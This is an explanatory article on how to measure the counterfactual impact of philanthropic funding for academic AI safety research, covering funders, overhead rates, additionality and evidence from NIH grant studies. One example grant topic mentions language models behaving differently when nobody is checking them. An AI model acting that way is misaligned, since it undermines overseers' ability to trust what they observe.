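# Measuring the counterfactual impact of philanthropic funding on academic AI safety research

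## Academic research grants and the funders of AI safety

Charitable foundations and wealthy donors pay university researchers to study how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The counterfactual impact of this money is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. Measuring it requires separating research that exists only because a foundation paid for it from research that would have gone ahead anyway, on a government grant or with no special funding. Economists have long studied the same problem in publicly funded science, mostly in biomedicine. AI safety is a younger field with a handful of large funders, and philanthropic funding for it has grown very fast since 2024.

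The best-known branch of AI safety is alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, defines it in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as research on making AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with humans still able to oversee and control them. Other researchers study what a model computes internally (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, or study how well models withstand deliberate attack. The field has no clear boundary, so any total for it depends on which research is included. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, covers only research on risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy and disinformation.

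### How a university grant works

A research grant normally goes to a university on behalf of a professor, the principal investigator, who writes the proposal and is responsible for the work. The university employs the staff and keeps the accounts. Much of the budget usually pays doctoral students, who do a lot of the day-to-day research while they train, and postdocs, who have a doctorate and work on contracts of a few years. In AI, the other big expense is computing, because experiments on large models need time on expensive chips. For example, the University of Waterloo reported a grant of $412,500 over two years for a team led by two professors at two Canadian universities (*Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025).

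In the 2026 call for proposals *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners offered up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones, over one or two years. The lead professor's university receives the money and passes shares on to any partner institutions. Applicants may budget for salaries, doctoral students, postdocs, equipment and cloud computing, and the award can cover the whole cost of a project. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that runs the call, pays in one-year instalments and decides whether to fund each further year after a progress report. It will consider paying in advance if a university cannot hire a postdoc without several years' money in hand.

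Research also depends on shared resources such as buildings, electricity, the accounts office and compliance staff. Universities recover part of these indirect costs, or overhead, by charging a percentage on each grant. Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026), a consultants' report for two American university associations, puts average overhead at 25% to 30% of a federally funded project's total budget, equivalent to 33% to 43% of its direct costs. Foundations pay much less. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps overhead for universities at 10% of direct costs, so a $110 grant may include $10 of overhead. Schmidt Sciences allows 10% of the whole award.

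A university that takes a foundation's grant therefore often has to cover some of the cost from other sources. On $1 million of direct costs, the gap between 10% and 33% is more than $230,000. The true gap could be smaller, because the associations behind the report were fighting a proposed 15% cap on federal overhead and had an interest in showing high costs, and because a computer science group may be cheaper to house than a biology laboratory. Even so, a funder that counts a whole project as its own impact is probably leaving out the university's share.

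Salary charges also make a grant's impact harder to measure. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* describes a pilot rule from November 2025 under which the Faculty of Arts and Sciences seeks at least 15% overhead on awards from foundations and nonprofits. If a sponsor's ceiling is lower, the faculty accepts the award only if it can recover the difference another way. One permitted way is to charge the grant for part of the professor's academic-year salary, which Harvard would otherwise have paid. This frees money that the university can spend on anything, and it need not add any research time.

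Grants for teaching relief can turn a professor's teaching hours into research hours by paying someone else to take over a course. Many American professors draw a nine-month salary and top it up with summer pay from grants. That pay may fund extra research, or it may cover a summer they would have spent on research anyway.

### Who pays, and how much

The estimates below come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled in summer 2026 from public grant lists, announcements and job advertisements. They cover all giving to AI safety, including policy work, training programmes and independent nonprofits. Some money appears twice because funders also give to each other.

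| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
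| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $10M | no estimate |
| Manifund | Open grantmaking platform | $6M | $6M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants, often to individuals | $3M | no estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | New pooled grant round | $0 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation | $0 | $4M |

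Coefficient Giving supplied over 70% of the 2025 column, so its decisions largely determine the field's philanthropic funding. The $1 billion figure for 2026 is uncertain. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff say they expect about that much AI grantmaking from Good Ventures, their main source of money. But a Coefficient Giving job advertisement uses the same round figure for AI and biosecurity together. In March 2026 its chief executive also warned, in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would put their time into starting new organisations that could absorb more money later.

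Neither the letter nor the bulletin separates academic recipients from the rest, so neither shows how much of this funding reaches universities. The closest figure is for technical AI safety research, for which Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants worth $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. Universities got only part of that. The funder also backs independent nonprofits, sometimes with grants far larger than a normal academic award. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a $36 million grant to one of them, Redwood Research. The average technical grant in 2025 was a little under $785,000, nearly twice the Waterloo award. That average is consistent with a portfolio that includes some very large non-academic grants, but it doesn't prove that there were any.

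Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, and by the *AI safety funder bulletin* its $10 million in 2025 went to 27 projects. Adding that to Coefficient Giving's technical total gives about $167 million. This is a rough ceiling on what the two committed to academic technical work that year, and the true sum must be lower. (Professors who study AI policy draw on other budgets, which the ceiling leaves out.)

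The growth is recent. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the funding it tracked for 2024 at about $111 million, of which $63.6 million came from Open Philanthropy. The 2025 column of the table adds up to about $550 million. The two counts use different methods and cover different funders, so they don't establish a fivefold rise in a year, but the tripling of Coefficient Giving's technical grants also suggests that funding grew.

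### How the money reaches academics

Many grants begin with an open call. Coefficient Giving says a detailed request for proposals in early 2025 helped triple its technical giving. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered grants lasting one to three years, with up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another. Successful applicants could also get time on its computers, help from software engineers and credits for using commercial models. In the larger tier, it gave priority to projects that were demonstrably a main focus for the lead professor.

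Grantmakers also seek out people to fund. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS listing for a fellowship with that funder's technical team, distinguishes passive grantmaking, where staff process incoming proposals, from active grantmaking, where they pitch neglected work to potential grantees. According to the listing, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. Its staff have since closed an open call to make room for more headhunting, which takes far more of their time per dollar. Staff time was still the main limit on the funder's growth in September 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

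How a professor comes to be funded probably affects the grant's counterfactual impact. A professor who answers an open call often had some version of the idea before the call appeared, while one whom a grantmaker persuades to take up a neglected topic might never have worked on it otherwise. I would not rely too heavily on this distinction, because applicants shape their ideas to fit calls and grantmakers tend to approach people who already work on related topics.

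Regranting puts another organisation between the donor and the professor. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also does its own safety research, runs a grant programme for academics and independent researchers with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. Its *Grantmaking* page lists projects at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts because it lacks the staff to evaluate applications. Its own backers overlap heavily with the funders in the table. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers.

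Fellowships fund individual researchers at the start of their careers. The Vitalik Buterin fellowship, associated with the Future of Life Institute, supports doctoral students and postdocs who want to work on existential risks from AI, and Open Philanthropy once ran an AI fellowship for doctoral students. Coefficient Giving now pays for some graduate study as part of its support for people changing careers. Companies sometimes give in-kind support. In August 2026, for example, the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

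Governments, companies and philanthropists also pool their money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies from Canada and Australia among the other backers. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, including projects by professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford.

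It had planned a second round for summer 2026, but its page for *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The page also lists sixteen backers, which makes it hard to divide credit among them. If one had not taken part, the fund might have supported fewer projects, or the other fifteen might have made up the difference.

### Philanthropy's share of university research

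Foundations provide a minority of the funding for American science as a whole. Basic and applied research at US universities and nonprofit research institutes cost nearly $115 billion in 2023, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). About 15% of that came directly from foundations and other nonprofits, or 21% including older gifts such as university endowments. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) estimates that philanthropy provided $27.0 billion in 2024, again 21% of the total, while the federal government provided $63.3 billion, or half.

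Those figures include nonprofit institutes, and the direct share looks smaller for universities alone. The federal statistics agency NCSES, in *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), puts university spending on research and development at over $117 billion in fiscal 2024. In its historical series, nonprofit organisations supplied $5.7 billion of the $83.6 billion spent in fiscal 2019, or about 7%. Universities supplied much more from their own money, $30.2 billion in fiscal 2024, or 26% of the total, according to AAU, an association of research universities.

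AI safety funding is small compared with all this, but less so compared with computer science funding. The NSF spends about $1 billion a year on computer science research, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, so the $167 million ceiling for Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences is about a sixth of that. This is enough to attract departments, but many of the professors who take the money could also apply to a federal agency or use their university's funds. Much related work already happens without AI safety funders. The same overview cites a rough estimate that academic research on neighbouring topics such as robustness and transparency, even when heavily discounted for relevance, contributes about as much to AI safety as the effective altruism movement, the philanthropic community that several of these funders come from.

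Some funders include counterfactual impact in their calls for applications. In *Grants*, the UK AI Security Institute invites research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" for its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. Applicants have a strong incentive to say their research qualifies, but they cannot easily prove it. Even after reading every paper its grantees write, the funder cannot see what they would have written without the grant.

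## What counts as the counterfactual impact of a grant

Suppose a professor applies for a grant to study whether language models behave differently when nobody is checking them. Let Y be the outcome the funder wants to increase, such as the number of papers she publishes on this topic over the next five years. Y(1) is its value if she gets the grant, and Y(0) is its value if she doesn't. The grant's counterfactual impact is Y(1) − Y(0). If she would publish six papers with the grant and four without it, the impact is two papers, even if she acknowledges the funder in all six.

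The funder will see either six papers or four, never both. *Problem of causal inference*, a section of an online statistics textbook, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who has the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery, but nobody will ever know that. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the textbook credits it to Rubin and to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

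Evaluators can estimate an average Y(0) from similar people who got no grant. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), written for the public funder UK Research and Innovation, gives two reasons why this is hard in research. Many researchers hold several grants, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. In a small new field, a programme may also support everyone eligible, which leaves nobody to compare them with. Overlapping grants are likely to be a serious problem in AI safety, where several funders back the same groups. The lack of a comparison group looks less serious, at least for the Alignment Project, which turned down most of its applicants.

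Y(0) is the outcome if the professor doesn't get the grant. She would still have her salary and her existing grants, and she could apply elsewhere. Funding for AI safety is growing, and academic interest probably is too, so many professors would be publishing more on the subject now even without a particular grant. Y(0) can therefore differ from her record before the grant.

### Three kinds of additionality

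In *What difference does it make?*, Buisseret, Cameron and Georghiou (1995) studied public support for research and development (R&D) in large firms. They separated the new activity that the support stimulated from activity that it subsidised but that would have gone ahead anyway. In research on government support for industry, the new activity is known as additionality, and evaluators usually distinguish three kinds.

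Input additionality is the increase in research money and staff that a grant causes. If a professor receives $400,000 and her university then withdraws $100,000 that it would have spent on her group, research spending rises by $300,000. *The Behavioural Additionality Dimension in Innovation Policies* (Antonioli and Marzucchi, 2010) reports a stricter definition, under which a firm's R&D spending must rise by more than the subsidy. That makes sense for schemes that require firms to put in their own money, but it would be a harsh test of a university grant that covers the whole cost of a project.

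Output additionality means the results, such as papers, software or datasets, that would not exist without the grant. This is closer to what most funders want, but counting formal outputs can miss real gains. Antonioli and Marzucchi note that small firms in traditional industries rarely produce patents even when they innovate. Similarly, a doctoral student might learn to run safety experiments but publish nothing until after the grant ends.

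Behavioural additionality concerns what researchers do and how they do it. Buisseret and colleagues coined the term and defined it, as quoted by Antonioli and Marzucchi, as "the change in a company's way of undertaking R&D" that results from policy. Georghiou, one of the three who coined it, argued in 2002 that support seldom determines whether a firm does a project, and more often leads the firm to do it on a larger scale, with a wider scope or sooner. Gök, in *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, found at least four meanings of the term in the scholarly literature, and at least four in a sample of 33 European evaluations from 2002 to 2007. Some cover only changes that end when the funding does, while others require a lasting change in how the organisation works. A professor who works on AI safety only for the three years of a grant would meet the first kind of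 definition but not the second.

Some evidence suggests that grants can change behaviour in this sense. Widmann (2023), in *The Behavioral Additionality of Government Research Grants*, studied 2,619 applications that 1,936 Austrian firms made between 2002 and 2005, and used a steep rise in the chance of approval around a certain evaluation score to estimate the effect of a grant. A grant raised the chance that a firm would apply for a European patent within four years by about 12 percentage points. The extra patents tended to combine technologies in unusual ways, with no apparent rise in conventional patents. The effect was concentrated in firms more than about five years old. Widmann's explanation is that ambitious projects in established firms have to compete with safe ones, and a grant can lead the firm to choose the ambitious project. Professors who run several projects face a similar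 choice, though their incentives are different and patents are a poor measure of academic research.

Gök also thinks of history as a tree, in which each decision opens further branches, and objects to the usual comparison of two parallel worlds, one with the support and one without, at a single moment. For example, a professor who doesn't get a grant might recruit a different student, whose idea leads to a different grant two years later. On this view, Y(1) − Y(0) is still the right quantity, but estimates of Y(0) become less reliable further into the future.

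### Output, value and credit

Funders can most easily count gross output, meaning everything their grantees produced with their money, but this can greatly overstate counterfactual impact. The UK Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (2009) drew on more than 280 evaluations of British economic development and regeneration schemes. It found that, at the regional level, an average of 43% of gross output would have happened anyway, with individual estimates ranging from 0% to 98%. University research is too different for the average to carry over, but the wide range is a good reason not to apply a standard discount to every grant.

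Counterfactual impact also differs from the value of the work. An excellent paper that would have appeared on the same day without the grant is not an impact of the grant, while a mediocre paper can be entirely additional, so a funder that looks only for additionality can choose badly. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills points out that a project with high returns and low additionality may be better value for money than one with low returns and high additionality. For example, funding a project worth 100 that has a 20% chance of needing the grant has an expected gain of 20, twice that of funding a project worth 10 that certainly needs it. *Additionality of EU framework programmes* (Luukkonen, 2000) classifies publicly funded R&D by its strategic value as well as its additionality, and argues for evaluating it over longer periods because the existing evaluation system rewarded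 short-term success.

People normally divide credit for a project into shares that add up to 100%, but funders' counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to any particular total. If a project would have collapsed if either of its two funders had not contributed, each can truthfully claim the whole project as its counterfactual impact.

### The project, the researcher and the field

The size of Y(1) − Y(0) also depends on whose output Y measures. Suppose a professor wins a grant for a new safety project and hires a postdoc to run it. The project would not exist without the grant, so the grant has added one project. But if she dropped another safety project to make time for it, her own output on AI safety may hardly change. If she instead keeps both projects going, but the postdoc would otherwise have joined another safety group and that group can't fill the post, she gains roughly what the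 other group loses. The field nominally gains a project but no researchers, though it may still benefit a little if the postdoc fits better in her group.

This can mislead an evaluator who compares funded researchers with unfunded ones. Cowling (2026), in *Methodological Possibilities for Capturing UKRI Value Added*, distinguishes five levels at which a research grant can have effects: the individual academic, collaborators, unconnected academics, business and society, and the whole economy. To estimate the effect on a project's members, he suggests comparing them with their long-standing collaborators outside the project. That comparison would overstate the effect if the project took staff from those collaborators. Suppose the funded group publishes two more papers because of the postdoc and the other group publishes two fewer. The comparison would show a gain of four papers, although the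 field's total output would be unchanged.

Economic development schemes have the same problem when a firm with public support takes business from its neighbours. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills collected estimates of these losses, which on average cancelled 21.5% of output within the sub-region and 29.6% within the larger region. The higher regional average is consistent with the idea that measuring over a wider area captures more of the losses, but the averages come from 158 and 367 estimates respectively, so part of the gap may reflect which schemes each one covers.

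A funder that wants more AI safety research to exist should care about a grant's effect on the field. The effect on the researcher is much easier to study, because funders keep records of who applied and databases list what each person published. But an estimate for researchers will overstate the effect on the field when grants mostly move people between safety groups, and it could understate the effect if one professor's work leads others to take up the subject.

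### Four hard cases

If a professor would have done the same work with other money, the grant adds nothing to the project, but it frees the other money, which someone will probably spend on something else. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* gives the example of a $10 million donation to a vaccination programme that a government would otherwise have paid for. The vaccinations "would have happened anyway", so the real effect of the donation is whatever the government does with its own $10 million instead. Similarly, a safety grant that replaces a federal grant in effect pays for the federal agency's next project.

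If a grant makes a paper appear a year earlier, its measured impact depends on when the funder counts. The grant has added a paper after one year but none after three. SfTI, a publicly funded research programme in New Zealand, counts earlier results as output additionality, while other evaluators treat speed as behavioural additionality. The value of the extra year matters more than the label. The UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026*, normally discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year, so £1,000 is worth £966 if it arrives a year later. On that basis, publishing the paper a year earlier adds about 3% to its value. In AI safety, the gain could be far larger if a method is useful only before developers release a certain kind of model, or zero if nobody would have used the paper during that year. The same reasoning applies when a rival group would have published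 the result a year later.

A student who takes up AI safety because of a fellowship gives up other work, and the value of that work should be subtracted from the fellowship's impact. *The Green Book 2026* illustrates the principle with a government loan to a business. The business hires workers whom other firms might have employed, perhaps more productively, and the loss of their work elsewhere is the social cost of the loan. Similarly, if the student would have worked on cancer, the fellowship's impact is the value of the safety research minus the value of the cancer research. A funder that cares only about AI safety could ignore this loss, but it would then be measuring its impact on AI safety rather than on the world. The loss is smaller if another student takes over the cancer project. If the student would otherwise have studied robustness, which many people consider relevant to AI safety,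 the net gain may be small by anyone's values.

The last case is a small grant that mainly signals quality to later funders. The grant itself pays for little, but a larger foundation notices it and gives the professor ten times as much. Not all of the later work counts as an impact of the first grant. The larger foundation might have found her anyway, since whatever impressed the first funder would probably have impressed the second. Even if the signal did change the foundation's decision, it would otherwise have spent the money on something else. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a charity that buys $5,000 of pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The programme saves 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so GiveWell counts 750. In the professor's case, we would subtract the work that the applicant who lost out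 to her would have done. A signal therefore does good only if it helps later funders choose better projects or persuades them to give more in total.

Evidence that early grants lead to later money doesn't show whether the grants worked as a signal to other funders. Widmann cites studies of American and European grant programmes in which young firms that won grants were more likely to attract venture capital afterwards. But the grant may have attracted investors by paying for a prototype they liked. The studies also measure only what happened to the winners, and a gain for them can be a loss for other firms looking for investment.

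### A formula for the value of a grant

Most of this fits into one calculation. Let p be the chance that another funder would have paid for the project, V_safety the value of the safety project, V_alternative the value of what the same people would otherwise have done, and V_freed the value of what the other funder does with the money it saves. The three values have to be in the same unit.

If another funder would have paid for the project, it happens with or without the grant, so V_safety cancels out. The grant's only effect is to free the other funder's money for something else. If nobody else would have paid, the grant replaces V_alternative with V_safety, and other funders' spending doesn't change.

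| | With the grant | Without the grant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder would have paid | V_safety + V_freed | V_safety | V_freed |
| Nobody else would have paid | V_safety | V_alternative | V_safety − V_alternative |

The first row has probability p and the second has probability 1 − p. Weighting each difference by its probability gives the expected change in value:

ΔV = (1 − p)(V_safety − V_alternative) + p·V_freed

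GiveWell makes a similar calculation for a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. By mid-2024 it put the chance that another major malaria funder would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It also estimated that money from one of those funders, the Global Fund, would otherwise do about 14% as much good. The higher chance in Togo is one important reason GiveWell rated the programme there at about 11 times the value of cash transfers, compared with 30 times in Sokoto. Its published explanation has no separate term for what the programme's staff would otherwise have done. A research funder needs such a term, because good researchers nearly always have something else useful to work on.

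The formula assumes that the other funder would have paid for the same project, in full and at the same time. If that funder would have paid only half, or a year later, the project would have been different and V_safety would not cancel out. A low p on its own is also weak evidence of additionality, because the researchers might have done the safety work with no special funding, and V_alternative must include that chance. For a professor who would have done it on her normal salary, V_alternative is close to V_safety, and the grant achieves little even if no other funder was interested.

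V_freed has to be a net figure, because the people who receive the freed money also give up other work. V_freed depends heavily on who the other funder is. The donor adviser Founders Pledge describes a model in which like-minded donors act as if they shared one budget, so money displaced from one project goes to the best unfunded opportunity. If that opportunity is about as good as the original project, V_freed is close to V_safety − V_alternative and p hardly matters. If the other funder is a government agency whose next award would be for unrelated computer science, an AI safety funder will probably value the freed money much less, and p matters a great deal.

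Freed money can also go unspent. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* considers a large donor who might still have funds when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning roughly AI that can do most things people can. If money has no use after that point, the leftover funds are worth nothing, so V_freed should be lower for anyone who expects AGI soon.

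The formula also omits signalling and the cost of the grant. A funder that thinks an award will attract other money has to add that effect separately, after subtracting what that money would otherwise have done. ΔV compares making the grant with leaving the money idle, but a real funder has other applicants. To choose between them, it would need to divide ΔV by the size of the grant and compare the result with the same ratio for its marginal grant, the one it would add with slightly more money or drop with slightly less.

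One could object that p and the three values are guesses. In June 2024, a reader asked GiveWell why it had chosen 20% for Sokoto and not 1% or 80%. A staff member agreed that such figures are "necessarily subjective guesses", but said that GiveWell has to make decisions and publishes ranges to show its uncertainty. In 2018, GiveWell had warned that putting numbers on very uncertain factors can give a false impression of certainty, but it did so anyway because it forced staff to decide how much each factor mattered.

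That is a reasonable defence of using the formula to make decisions, though it doesn't turn the result into a measurement. A funder that refuses to guess p still has to decide whether to make the grant, and often its decision makes sense only if p is low. Writing the guesses down at least shows two grantmakers which ones they disagree about. Some guesses are also easier to check than others. GiveWell has occasionally checked how many of the programmes it declined found money elsewhere, and an AI safety funder could do the same with rejected applicants. The funder has no comparable check on V_safety, because researchers have no agreed unit for the value of a safety paper and may not know for years whether the work reduced any risk.

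## How much a grant adds to a researcher's output

The simplest way to estimate a grant's effect is to compare how many papers winners and losers publish afterwards, but this can show a large gap even when the grant does nothing. Suppose 100 professors apply for 50 grants. Half of them are prolific and will each publish 16 papers over the next five years with or without a grant, and the other half will each publish 10. The reviewers are fairly good at recognising prolific researchers, so 40 of these win grants, along with 10 of the others. The winners then average 14.8 papers and the losers 11.2. Each grant appears to have added 3.6 papers, but the whole gap comes from which professors the reviewers chose.

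This is a selection effect, a difference between funded and unfunded researchers that existed before the grant. In this example, the gap would be zero if the funder chose grantees by lottery and six papers if its reviewers were perfect. So the better a funder is at picking people, the more this comparison overstates the effect of its grants.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by comparing applicants of similar age, field and publication record. But reviewers also respond to things that aren't in the data, such as the quality of the idea, and a good idea might have led to good papers even without the grant.

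### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

Regression discontinuity avoids much of this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff. If a funder scores every proposal and funds the best ones until the money runs out, the proposals on either side of the cutoff may differ by only a fraction of a point. Reviewers can't reliably distinguish proposals that close in quality, so the two groups should be alike except for the grant. If later output jumps at the cutoff, the grant is the likely cause.

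*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) is the best-known use of this method to study science funding. It covers applications from 1980 to 2000 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 5, and each institute within the NIH funded applications roughly in order of score. The cutoff depended on the institute's budget and that year's competition, so applicants couldn't know it in advance or aim for a score just inside it.

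In practice, some people with good scores went without a grant and some with poor scores got one. Directors occasionally funded applications out of order, and rejected applicants could revise their proposals and try again. Once Jacob and Lefgren had allowed for the score itself, landing on the right side of the cutoff raised the chance of eventually getting a research grant by only about 16 percentage points. A simple correction is to divide one jump by the other:

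effect of a grant = (jump in average output at the cutoff) ÷ (jump in the share of applicants funded at the cutoff)

For example, if output rises by 0.2 papers at the cutoff and the share funded rises by 20 percentage points, a grant adds one paper on average for each person whose funding depended on the cutoff. Jacob and Lefgren used a more elaborate version that includes applicants further from the cutoff and fits a smooth curve relating scores to later output.

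Jacob and Lefgren's main sample has 54,742 applications from 18,135 researchers for the standard NIH research grant, worth $1.7 million on average. A second sample has 13,462 applications for postdoctoral fellowships. The publication database listed authors only by surname and initials, so they kept only applicants with uncommon surnames. The table gives their estimates of how many papers an award added in the five years after the application.

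| Comparison of winners and losers | Research grants | Postdoctoral fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.58 | 0.83 |
| Adjusted for score, institute and year | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| Also adjusted for applicants' background | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Also adjusted for earlier papers and funding | 1.18 | 0.65 |
| Based on the cutoff | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The adjustments remove more than half of the raw gap for research grants, leaving about one extra paper over five years. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers in that time, so Jacob and Lefgren put the gain at roughly 7%. Over ten years, the gain in papers was about twice as large.

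The cutoff-based estimate of 0.85 papers is close to the one from the adjusted comparison but much less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.07 to 2.77 papers, so the data are compatible with a grant having no effect and with it raising output by almost a fifth. Even this precision required tens of thousands of applications, far more than any AI safety funder has.

The study was published in a journal in 2011, and later papers cite the same main result from that version. *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) reports it as about one additional publication over five years, and *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018) reports it as a 7% increase.

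Fellowships had a larger relative effect. The cutoff-based estimate is 0.86 additional papers over five years, a statistically significant gain of nearly 20% over the about 4.6 papers published by unsuccessful fellowship applicants. Fellowships also seem to have kept some people in research. In estimates that adjust for applicants' records without using the cutoff, a fellowship raised the chance of publishing anything in those five years by 11% in relative terms, and the chance of publishing five or more papers by 23%.

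The likely reason is that a fellowship was often a young researcher's main or only income, while an established professor had a salary and usually other grants. The same may be true of AI safety fellowships, although computer science postdocs can usually find well-paid work in industry, some of which is also research.

### A warning sign in the data

A grant can't change what someone published before applying for it. Researchers who use regression discontinuity therefore repeat the analysis on earlier output, where they should find no effect. Jacob and Lefgren found none for fellowships. For research grants, they estimated that winners had published 5.5 fewer papers than losers in the ten years before applying, when losers averaged about 25. Winners had also received about $300,000 less from the NIH beforehand.

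Some of this imbalance could be chance, because the 24 earlier characteristics show no significant imbalance when tested together. But earlier publications and funding, which best predict later output, are significantly imbalanced when tested separately. Jacob and Lefgren conclude that their cutoff-based estimate is probably too low because winners started from a weaker position, so they treat it as a lower bound. They treat the adjusted comparison as an upper bound because selection probably still inflates it.

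On that argument, the true effect lies between 0.85 and 1.18 papers, but this range looks too narrow because it leaves out sampling error, which is larger than the gap between the two numbers. The lower figure also depends heavily on adjustments for applicants' earlier records. The cutoff-based estimate is −2.3 papers without these adjustments and ranges from −0.26 to 1.49 with them, depending on the shape of the fitted curve and how far from the cutoff the sample extends. A small effect is still the most reasonable interpretation, but the evidence for it comes as much from ordinary statistical adjustment as from the cutoff.

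The estimate also reflects only applicants who, once rejected, failed again or never reapplied. It leaves out those who revised their proposals and later won, because the cutoff did not change whether they were funded. Some of those who never reapplied probably had other money, so Jacob and Lefgren expect the estimate to be somewhat smaller than the effect on everyone near the cutoff.

A count of papers also misses changes of subject, which the economist Kyle Myers has studied among NIH applicants.

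### Does money matter little, or do losers find it elsewhere?

Jacob and Lefgren offer two explanations for the small effect. Extra money may add little to an established researcher's output, in which case more grants of the same kind will produce little research. Alternatively, money may matter a great deal, but applicants who lose one grant replace it with another. In that case, the same research happens with or without the grant, which mainly frees another funder's money.

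Their model of replacement funding treats research as a competitive market. It assumes many funders, all of which want to put their money where an extra dollar produces the most research. They know how able each researcher is and how much money she already has. Within any one lab, each extra dollar produces less than the one before. Funders therefore move money between labs until an extra dollar produces the same amount of research in every funded lab.

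If the NIH then turns one of these labs down, the lab is short of money, so an extra dollar produces more there than elsewhere. Other funders give the lab money until that difference disappears. In this model, the NIH grant has no effect on the lab's output, however productive research money is.

Other funders will only partly replace a missing grant if funders have different aims or know different things about the applicant. A professor whose topic interests only one funder cannot get the same proposal funded elsewhere. Some AI safety projects may be in this position, but robustness research is less likely to be, since federal agencies already support it.

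Jacob and Lefgren tested the model in two ways, first by checking whether NIH winners received less from the NSF. Their cutoff-based estimate is a fall of about $22,000, which is small next to a $1.7 million award. (They date the fall to the first five years after the application in the text, but to years six to ten in the results table.) They took it as evidence of a small amount of displacement and noted that the NSF is only one of many possible funding sources.

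I would read this result differently. Unsuccessful applicants averaged only about $33,000 from the NSF, and a fall of $22,000 is two thirds of that. The test could not have shown a large displacement in dollars, so it is weak evidence against the model.

Jacob and Lefgren also read the acknowledgements in 840 papers by applicants to the three largest NIH institutes, published three to five years after the application. About 83% named at least one funder, and the average paper named 2.45. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were just as likely to name a funder as papers by successful ones, and the difference in the number of funders was not statistically significant. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that researchers who are denied a grant get support from co-authors, smaller funders and universities instead.

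These papers provide only modest evidence that outside funders supported the applicants the NIH rejected. If they had, rejected applicants' papers should name more non-NIH funders than successful applicants' papers, but the difference was close to zero. More than half of the rejected applicants' papers acknowledged NIH money. Nearly four fifths of the applications in the main sample came from people who had received NIH funding in the previous five years, so many rejected applicants were probably using other NIH grants, either their own or a colleague's. Acknowledgements also don't show how much each funder paid, and projects abandoned for lack of money left no papers to examine.

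Other evidence suggests that more funding does increase output, with diminishing returns. Mairesse and colleagues followed 240 professors at a small, highly selective American university from 2000 to 2010. In their preliminary results, a 10% increase in a professor's total public funding raised the number of papers by about 3.3%, but lowered the average impact factor of the journals by about 1.1%. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling a professor's funding would produce about 25% more papers. However, an elite university may not be typical, and the professors' funding did not change at random.

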